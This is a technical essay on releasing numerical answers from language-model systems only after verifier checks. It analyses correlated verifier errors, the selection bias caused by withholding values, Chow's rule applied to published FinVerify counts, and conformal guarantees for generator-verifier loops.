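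When a system retries by generating new answers, a wrong answer needs to pass only one check to be released. Requiring the same answer to pass several checks makes mistakes less likely to get through. The benefit can be much smaller than it seems, because mistakes that pass one check tend to be ones the verifier is likely to miss again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* gives an example in which half of the answers are right, all right answers pass, and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. After five checks, 0.24% of the released answers would be wrong if the checks were independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same wrong answer, 4.7% would be wrong.

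Real attempts are not independent either. If the generator keeps proposing the same wrong number, a verifier with fixed rules keeps rejecting it, and retries do no harm. If it tries different numbers, a match by chance becomes likely. A random three-digit number had a one in three chance of matching something in the long filing described earlier, so five different tries have about an 87% chance of producing at least one match. Telling the generator why a number was rejected may help it find the right one, but may also teach it to produce wrong numbers that pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether the false-accept rate rises with each attempt, but have not yet done so.

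### Correct numbers, wrong average

Even if every released number is right, together they can give a false picture. Suppose a report covers 100 firms, of which 90 grew by 5% and 10 by 40%, and the assistant gets every figure right. A plausibility check withholds any growth above 25% unless a second source confirms it, which happens for only two of the ten fast-growing firms. The average of the released figures is

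$$\frac{90 \times 5\% + 2 \times 40\%}{92} \approx 5.8\%$$

The true average is 8.5%. Coverage is 92% and selective risk is zero, yet the average of the released values is about a third too low. Fast-growing firms also appear to make up 2% of the total instead of 10%. The median is 5% with or without the withheld values, so the size of the error depends on which statistic the reader needs.

In the notation of the first section, with $Y$ as the true value, the error in the average is

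$$\frac{E[Y g]}{E[g]} - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,g)}{\phi(g)}$$

The covariance between release and value is negative when the system withholds high values more often than low ones. Here it is −2.52 percentage points, and dividing by the coverage of 0.92 gives an error of −2.7 points in the released average. If release is unrelated to the value, the covariance is zero and the released average is off only by chance.

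Statisticians call values "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the other recorded data. Missing values are easier to correct for when there is no such dependence. For example, if a verifier fails more often on small firms, but equally often on fast and slow growers of the same size, the analyst can give each remaining small firm more weight. By contrast, after the plausibility check, the released growth rates don't show that the missing firms grew quickly.

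Publication bias works in the same way, because journals are more likely to publish some results than others. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published articles with the records of the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the other 36, and 11 of those 14 articles presented the result as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to be positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's judgment. Even if every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have been positive.

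Retries can fill gaps in the data with wrong values that look plausible. Suppose the system retries whenever a growth rate looks implausible, and each of the eight firms ends up with a wrong but ordinary-looking 5%. Coverage is now 100% and the average is 5.7%, hardly worse than before, but eight figures are wrong and the reader has no missing values to show that there was a problem.

### Checks that distort less

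Checks based on a number's size, such as plausible ranges and limits on the change since the last period, are the most prone to this problem. Relative tolerances and the American health agency's rule on relative interval width can also cause it, because they tend to withhold small values.

Matching a number against a source is less prone to this bias, because a growth rate of 40% matches its record as easily as one of 5%. But the availability of a readable source may still depend on the growth rate, since fast-growing firms may be younger, publish later or have accounts that are harder to read. If the match fails for 5% of the slow growers and 30% of the fast ones, the released average is about 7.6%, which is closer to the true average of 8.5% than the plausibility check's result but still too low.

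A plausibility check does less damage if it is used only to choose which numbers to examine further. The system can compare a surprising figure with the accounts and release it if they match, much as a laboratory technologist releases an extreme potassium result after checking the sample. However, checking only surprising figures misses errors that look ordinary, such as last year's 5% growth reported for a firm that grew by 40%. A designer who wants reliable averages should therefore check every figure against the accounts.

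### Disclosing what is missing

A report should state how many figures it was meant to contain, how many it released, and how many it withheld for each reason. The count has to start from the original list, because some cases may never reach the gate. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own tests, a program could handle only one kind of check and returned nothing for the others, so 24 of the processes they meant to test were missing from every count.

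Readers also need to know whether the withheld figures differ from the rest. The report can compare characteristics that do not depend on the unconfirmed numbers, such as each firm's industry, size and age. It should describe any rule that depends on the value, and place the warning next to the average it affects:

> Average growth was 5.8% among the 92 firms with released figures. Eight figures are missing because they were above 25% and no second source confirmed them. If they are right, the average for all 100 firms is higher.

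With this information, a reader can work out that the average for all 100 firms is at least 7.3% if the eight figures are right. The note reveals something about unconfirmed values, which a refusal about a single firm should not do, so it describes the group without naming the firms. If the report gave only the number of missing figures, the reader would not know whether the average was too high or too low.

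The best way to measure the distortion is to take a random sample of the withheld cases and find their true values by other means. Suppose a larger report has 1,000 firms in the same proportions and withholds 80 figures. If someone checks 20 of these and finds an average growth of 40%, the estimate for all the firms is 0.92 × 5.76% + 0.08 × 40% = 8.5%. The sample has to include the hard cases, because checking only firms with easily available accounts would repeat the same kind of selection.

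## Can the classifier's criteria be carried over to verifier-gated numbers?

A designer can compute coverage and selective risk for any system that releases some answers and withholds others, so both measures apply to a gate for numbers as they stand. The criteria for choosing what to release are harder to transfer. Chow's rule, the risk cap and the coverage floor all rank answers by risk and put a threshold somewhere along the ranking. A gate differs from a classifier in three ways that matter here:

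- A confidence score can take many values, but a verdict has only two or three.
- A classifier abstains when that costs less than guessing. A fail-closed gate has a duty to withhold any number that has not passed, including one that is probably right.
- The classifier's theory takes the selection function as given, whereas a verifier can misread the evidence or be out of service.

Nobody appears to have settled the whole question, but published counts are enough to answer parts of it.

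### Testing the hard rule against Chow's rule

The hard rule releases a number only if it has passed verification. The counts Guan and colleagues published for FinVerify on Agent Finance Reasoning show when Chow's rule would lead to the same decision.

| Verdict | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90 | 21 | 23.3% |
| Abstain | 67 | 34 | 50.7% |
| Reject | 200 | 135 | 67.5% |

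If the designer knows only the verdict on each answer, every accepted answer has a conditional risk of 23.3%, which Chow's rule compares with the reject cost. The hard rule is best for reject costs between 0.233 and 0.507. Below that range, the designer should withhold even the accepted answers. Above it, the designer should also release the answers on which the verifier abstained, and above 0.675, the rejected ones as well. The next table gives the total loss over all 357 answers, counting 1 for each mistake.

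| Reject cost | Withhold everything | Hard rule | Also release abstained answers | Release everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 48 | 75 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 101 | 115 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 214 | 181 | 175 | 190 |
| 0.8 | 286 | 235 | 215 | 190 |

The hard rule is best if a mistake is between 2.0 and 4.3 times as bad as a withheld answer. Many people would consider a wrong figure in a published report much worse than that, and for them this verifier's accepted answers are too unreliable to release without a further check.

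The limits of the range are uncertain because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 16% to 33% among accepted answers and 39% to 62% among abstained ones, so the data clearly support the hard rule only for reject costs between about 0.33 and 0.39.

The range also varies a great deal between sets of questions. The same arithmetic on the paper's other counts, leaving out answers without a number, gives:

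| Questions | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among abstained | Wrong among rejected | Hard rule is best if a mistake is this many times as bad as a withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 0.2% | 1 of 1 | 84.7% | 1.2 to 485 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 12.1% | 41.2% | 64.7% | 2.4 to 8.3 |
| FinQA | 11.0% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 3.1 to 9.1 |
| TAT-QA | 7.9% | 20.6% | 23.5% | 4.9 to 12.7 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 23.3% | 50.7% | 67.5% | 2.0 to 4.3 |

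On XBRLFiling, where the verifier has an independent source, the hard rule is best under almost any weighting of mistakes against withheld answers. On TAT-QA, more than three quarters of the rejected answers were right, so a designer who thinks a mistake is four times as bad as a withheld answer should release everything. No single weighting makes the hard rule best on all five sets.

A designer with a duty to withhold can still use Chow's rule, by applying the duty first and then the rule to the numbers that passed. The duty allows this because it forbids releasing numbers that have not passed but doesn't require releasing every number that has. The rule can then change what is released only at low reject costs, where it withholds some or all of the passed numbers. At higher reject costs, the duty increases the total loss on the 357 answers, by about 6 at a reject cost of 0.6 and about 45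 at 0.8.

### Reasons for a hard rule, and objections

Expected loss leaves out several reasons to use the hard rule despite that drawback. One is that an auditor can verify that a system followed the rule, but can't confirm from a log that a particular number had a 95% chance of being right. FinVerify records the protocol, function and piece of evidence behind each verdict, so an auditor can look up any released number and confirm that it passed.

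A hard rule is also easy to promise. Solatorio describes the fail-closed behaviour of Proof-Carrying Numbers as a contract with the user, who can rely on every marked number having matched a record under a stated policy. A supplier could put this promise in a customer agreement, and both sides could tell whether the supplier had kept it. However, Solatorio notes that a mark ties a number to its data provider, which may hesitate to take part if it fears liability.

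A request to publish a number that failed its check is also harder to disguise than a request to lower a confidence threshold. When a report is due and a figure is missing, a manager can ask to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, and the change may look like routine tuning.

Finally, the designer may not know the reject cost. The designer can then compare the rules by their largest possible excess loss, which is how much more each could lose on the 357 answers than the best rule for the true cost. If the reject cost could be anything from 0 to 0.7, this figure is 21 for the hard rule, 55 for also releasing the abstained answers, 60 for withholding everything and 190 for releasing everything, so the hard rule is a cautious choice. If the reject cost could be as high as 1, the hard rule's largest excess loss rises to 98, and releasing the abstained answers too is safer, at 65.

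The main objection is that a reader who sees only that a number passed cannot tell how likely it is to be wrong. The same rule with the same verifier gave a selective risk of 0.2% on one set of questions and 23.3% on another. Guan and colleagues call this danger "false assurance". They say that an accepted claim is not an audit opinion, and that FinVerify does not approve outputs.

A hard rule also requires judgement when it is set, because somebody has to choose the tolerance, the sources that count as evidence and the checks that apply. A manager who can't release a failed number may still be able to widen the tolerance until it passes. Solatorio lists badly set policies among the risks of his protocol, because overly strict ones frustrate users with too many failures and overly lenient ones make the mark less meaningful.

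FinVerify withheld 98 of the 167 right answers on Agent Finance Reasoning. A user who needs one of those figures may get it unchecked from a search engine or another chatbot. This is a reason to label numbers, as Solatorio's protocol does, instead of withholding them, though a label protects only readers who notice it.

The hard rule is easiest to defend where an independent source settles most questions, as on XBRLFiling. Elsewhere, a designer needs to trade coverage against risk. That requires recovering a risk-coverage curve from a gate, which can be attempted in at least four ways.

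### Changing how strict the check is

The verifier's settings can serve as the threshold. Solatorio suggests offering presets such as "strict", "rounded" and "approximate", and says that stricter rules give higher trust but lower coverage. If a looser policy accepts everything that a stricter one accepts, the sets of released numbers are nested, as they are under a confidence threshold. Tightening the policy then can't increase the number of mistakes released, although it can increase the error rate.

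Suppose an assistant reports the growth rates of 100 countries to one decimal place and gets 99 right. For Malaysia, it gives the Philippines' growth rate and attaches the identifier of the Philippines' record, so the value matches the cited record but is for the wrong country. The database stores most rates to many decimal places, but ten of the cited records, including the Philippines', give the rate to exactly one.

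| Policy | Numbers released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Match after rounding to one decimal place | 100 | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The stricter policy removes 90 right numbers and no wrong ones, so selective risk rises tenfold. Under the exact policy, the numbers that failed are more reliable than the ones that passed. The policy tests how precisely the number matches the record, but the mistake is in the binding, so being stricter about decimals doesn't affect it.

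As with the ten predictions at the start, tightening the verifier helps only if the numbers it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. For example, when Sedoc and colleagues required their verifier to challenge an argument before accepting it, both coverage and the error rate fell.

FinVerify's records would allow a fuller test. Its language model prepares the inputs without reference to the list of protocols, and fixed rules handle the remaining steps. When Guan and colleagues added the policies on comparability and financial definitions, they reran the rules on stored inputs without calling the model again. Someone could rerun the rules with one protocol removed at a time and plot the results. Guan and colleagues have not published results by protocol, and they say that a risk-coverage analysis is still needed.

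They would probably learn less from varying the tolerance. The check that applies a company's own formula allows a difference of about 0.01%. The wrong figure for Texas Instruments' current assets was 35% too low, so it would fail at any sensible tolerance. A wider tolerance mostly lets in figures that differ by rounding.

When policies are nested, tightening can only remove mistakes, so conformal risk control can limit the share of all numbers that are both wrong and released. That share is 1% under both policies in the example, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Learn then Test can limit selective risk, because it still works when a stricter policy raises the risk.

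### Adding a confidence threshold after the gate

Another way is to release a number only if it has passed verification and its confidence score is high enough. The threshold can only remove numbers from those that passed, so the system still meets its duty to withhold the rest. FinVerify's curve would start at 25.2% coverage and 23.3% risk. If the scores ranked the accepted answers perfectly, risk would fall to zero at 19.3% coverage, where only the 69 correct answers are released. If the ranking were random, risk would stay at 23.3%.

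The evidence on confidence scores is mixed, and most of it comes from answers that had not been through a verifier gate. In Kim and colleagues' tests on scientific references, each program gave a probability that a reference was false, and the researchers set aside the references with probabilities closest to 0.5. With a small loss of coverage, the better-calibrated language models flagged noticeably fewer real references, but the method did not help bibtex-updater. Phalod tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on school science questions and found that its error at 50% coverage was 32.1% with self-verification, compared with 46.2% with average likelihood. On questions that invite misconceptions, the same model never achieved useful coverage at a low error rate.

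A confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones overall may fail to do so among the answers that pass the verifier. Suppose an assistant gives 60 right answers, 20 clumsy wrong ones that all score lower than the right ones, and 20 convincing wrong ones with the same spread of scores as the right ones. A right answer then outscores a wrong one in 75% of comparisons. If the verifier rejects all the clumsy answers and passes the rest, the figure falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. One of Lee's attempts to rank answers that had passed QueryProof's checks did worse than random.

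The designer therefore has to test the score on answers that have passed the verifier, so there are fewer to test on. Selection with Guaranteed Risk can then set the threshold, but certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 released answers. FinVerify accepted only 90 in its hardest test.

### Using the likelihood ratio as a score

Aksu suggests getting the score from the verifier itself. Each verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is right by some factor, called its likelihood ratio. If a mistake costs $c_{\text{err}}$ and an abstention $c_{\text{abs}}$, Aksu derives Chow's rule in this form: release the answer if

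$$\log(\text{odds that it is right}) \ge \log\frac{c_{\text{err}} - c_{\text{abs}}}{c_{\text{abs}}}$$

With costs of 1 and 0.25, the odds have to be at least 3 to 1. FinVerify's counts on Agent Finance Reasoning give these ratios, with the resulting risk for the tested agents and for a hypothetical assistant that is right 92% of the time:

| Verdict | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Risk, tested agents (47% right) | Risk, assistant 92% right |
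|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 41.3% | 11.1% | 3.74 | 23.3% | 2.3% |
| Abstain | 19.8% | 17.9% | 1.10 | 50.7% | 7.3% |
| Reject | 38.9% | 71.1% | 0.55 | 67.5% | 13.7% |

An abstention has a ratio close to 1, so it gives almost no evidence about whether the answer is right, which fits its meaning of "cannot tell".

The last column shows how a better assistant weakens the case for the hard rule. If the ratios stayed the same, the hard rule would be best only for someone who thinks a mistake is between about 14 and 44 times as bad as a withheld answer. For someone who thinks a mistake is only 5 times as bad, it would be better to release even the rejected answers, because 86% of them would be right.

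With a single verdict, the score still has only three values and the curve only three points, but several checks give more. Suppose passing a source check multiplies the odds by 3 and failing it multiplies them by 0.2, while for a formula check the multipliers are 2 and 0.5. The four combinations then have ratios of 6, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The score ranks the last three groups, whereas a gate that requires a number to pass both checks withholds all three without distinguishing between them.

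Aksu proves that risk never rises with the threshold if the score is the true log-odds. *Odds Law* is a work of theory, however, and the proofs rest on conditions that real verifiers often break:

- **Independent errors.** The ratios of several checks multiply only if their errors are independent. In FinVerify, the protocol on sources supplies the evidence that the other four protocols use, so one wrong quotation can mislead them all. Iyengar likewise treats repeated checks of the same answer as dependent.
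- **New evidence.** Aksu proves that a series of verifiers reading the same evidence cannot do better than the best decision based on that evidence. A further check that rereads the same table adds little, and its ratio should be close to 1.
- **Ratios measured on the same assistant.** The last column of the table assumes that FinVerify would treat a better assistant's answers as it treated the agents'. VeriFin's false-reject rate varied widely between models, so that column is only an illustration.
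- **No gaming.** A generator that searches for answers that will pass can find the wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Aksu replaces the ordinary false-accept rate with the highest rate that any such search could achieve. If that equals the rate at which right answers pass, a pass is worthless.

A designer can avoid assuming independence by measuring the share of wrong answers for each combination of check results. But five checks with three possible results each give 243 combinations, and 357 labelled answers would leave most of them nearly empty. The designer would have to merge the combinations into a few groups, then use new labelled answers to measure the risk in each group.

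### Sending withheld numbers to a second decision maker

The last way is to pass withheld numbers to someone else. In the theory of deferral, the reject cost is then the expected loss from that person's decision, including the time it takes them. If a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time and a review is 0.3 times as bad as a mistake, the reject cost is 0.35. For FinVerify, this is in the range where the hard rule is best, so the accepted answers should go out and the rest should go to the reviewer. If a review were only 0.1 times as bad as a mistake, the reject cost would be 0.15 and the reviewer should see every answer.

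Review can raise coverage and lower risk at the same time because it adds new evidence. For example, a reviewer who makes no mistakes could do both by confirming withheld answers, even without being able to correct them.

| Answers reviewed | Answers released | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 21 | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| The 67 abstained | 123 | 21 | 34.5% | 17.1% |
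| All 267 withheld | 188 | 21 | 52.7% | 11.2% |

A reviewer with limited time should start with the abstentions, since about half of them are right, compared with a third of the rejections. Reviewing either group leaves the 21 mistakes in place, because they are among the accepted answers. To reduce them, the reviewer would also have to check some of the accepted answers.

The second decision maker can also be a model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed set of passages. Two roles quote evidence, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. A model auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing which role proposed it. The procedure either issues a certificate with a verdict or abstains.

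On its own, the certificate method was right on 153 to 164 claims, because it abstained on almost half. A single nine-billion-parameter model acting as judge was right on 186. When the certificates decided the claims they covered and the judge decided the rest, the total rose to 195. This gain was modest, and a majority vote over five readings by the same judge reached 196 at a similar cost. Across the judges tested, certificates raised accuracy by 3 to 10 percentage points but also overturned 4 to 5% of the judge's correct verdicts.

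These were claims rather than numbers, and the models were small. The design also differs from human review, because a laboratory technologist who releases a held result has carried out a further check, which can count as a pass under a hard rule. A judge that only outputs its own verdict where the certificate procedure abstained adds no such check, so using it as a fallback gives up the hard rule.

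### What a guarantee would need

None of these four ways guarantees an error rate by itself. A guarantee for numbers that pass a gate would need four things, and recent work supplies some of them.

Judging whether released answers are right requires labels that do not come from the verifier. If the verifier's verdict decides what counts as right, every released answer is right by definition. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds throughout a language model's use, but it defines a mistake as an answer that fails the verifier's check. This definition suits tasks where the verifier is the standard, but it does not count errors that the verifier misses.

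Even a perfect checker can be the wrong source of labels. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that translates competition mathematics problems into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A separate judge compares each translation with the original problem. With the judge, the system certified answers to 63.3% of the problems, all of them correct. Without it, the system certified answers to 36.7%, and 45.5% of those answers were wrong. The proofs were valid, but they proved something other than the original problem, much as a number can be right but come from the wrong account. Labels taken from the proof checker would therefore have shown no errors.

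**Calibration of the generator, verifier and retries together.** Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, come closest to this. They use past runs of the whole loop in which a slower, more reliable check, the "oracle", has labelled every attempt. The runs must be independent of one another, but within a run the generator may adapt to the verifier's feedback in any way. Their method has three steps:

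1. For each new attempt, compare the verifier's recent scores with those of past attempts at the same round that turned out to be wrong. This gives an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the new attempt is wrong.
2. Accept the attempt if its e-value exceeds a limit that depends on the target error rate and on the share of the error budget assigned to that round.
3. Use further labelled runs to choose how far the limits can be relaxed.

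If $\hat{L}$ is an estimate of how much more typical a score is of right attempts than of wrong ones, $W$ is the new attempt's scores and $W_1, \dots, W_N$ are those of the $N$ past wrong attempts, the e-value is

$$(N+1)\,\frac{\hat{L}(W)}{\hat{L}(W) + \hat{L}(W_1) + \dots + \hat{L}(W_N)}$$

The full method refits the estimate for each attempt, leaving that attempt out. The e-value cannot exceed $N+1$, so strong evidence requires many past mistakes. With a target of 5% and a budget spread evenly over ten rounds, the first acceptance needs an e-value of 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200, which requires at least 199 wrong attempts on record for that round. The 190 wrong answers in Agent Finance Reasoning would be nine too few. The third step is included because fixed limits like this can be too cautious.

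When the loop stops at its first acceptance, the guarantee limits the share of all runs that end with a wrong answer accepted. A run that accepts nothing counts as having no error, so this share is not the selective risk. If the loop accepts an answer in half of its runs, a limit of 5% allows 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on protein design, with AlphaFold 3 as the oracle and a program that needs less compute as the verifier. They did not test it on figures in reports.

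**A loss suited to numbers.** Guan and colleagues label answers only as right or wrong, and the cut-off can hide sizeable errors. For FinQA and TAT-QA, they counted an answer as right if it was within 1% or one unit of the reference value. If the unit is a percentage point, an answer of 8.0% growth would count as right when the true figure was 7.2%.

The definitions in the classifier's theory work with any loss, as Inácio and colleagues point out for forecasts. Yu and Liu's proposed certificate works with any loss that has an upper limit. A designer could assign a loss of 1 to a figure with the wrong entity, period, unit or definition. For other figures, the loss could rise in proportion to the relative error and reach 1 at 10%, so a figure that is 2% off would have a loss of 0.2.

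Yu and Liu's method doesn't include a verifier or retries, but a designer could treat the whole loop as one selective predictor. The designer would run the loop on labelled questions and record whether it answered each one and how large the loss was. With five candidate settings, a coverage floor of 20% and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least about 1,300 labelled questions. This seems the most direct way to carry the classifier's guarantees over to a gate, though no published work appears to have tested it on numbers.

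**A term for verifier outages.** Outages change the selective risk of a fail-open gate. If the verifier is down for a share $u$ of cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, selective risk is

$$R = \frac{(1-u)\,\phi R_1 + u R_0}{(1-u)\,\phi + u}$$

where $\phi$ and $R_1$ are coverage and selective risk when the verifier works, and $R_0$ is the error rate of unchecked numbers. In the earlier example of 1,000 figures a day, a verifier that is down 5% of the time raises selective risk from 0.9% to 1.3%. A designer who calibrated the system only on days without outages would miss this.

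No 2026 work appears to include such a term. In Hegazy and colleagues' model, the verifier returns a score in every round. *Conformal Selective Acting* allows for checks that arrive late or never happen. If the system checks only a random fifth of cases, the guarantee still holds, but certifying a threshold may take up to five times as long on average. Real outages are not random in this way, because verifiers tend to time out on difficult documents. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of theorem proving, counts an attempt as unsuccessful if the proof checker fails to run. In one comparison this affected two of 5,903 attempts, so the choice had little effect.

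An outage also affects many figures at once, so if the verifier fails for a day, the 1,000 affected figures are not 1,000 independent cases. To include outages in a guarantee, a designer should therefore sample whole days and treat each day as one case. By the binomial bound, it would take about 300 outage-free days to show with 95% confidence that outages affect fewer than 1% of days.
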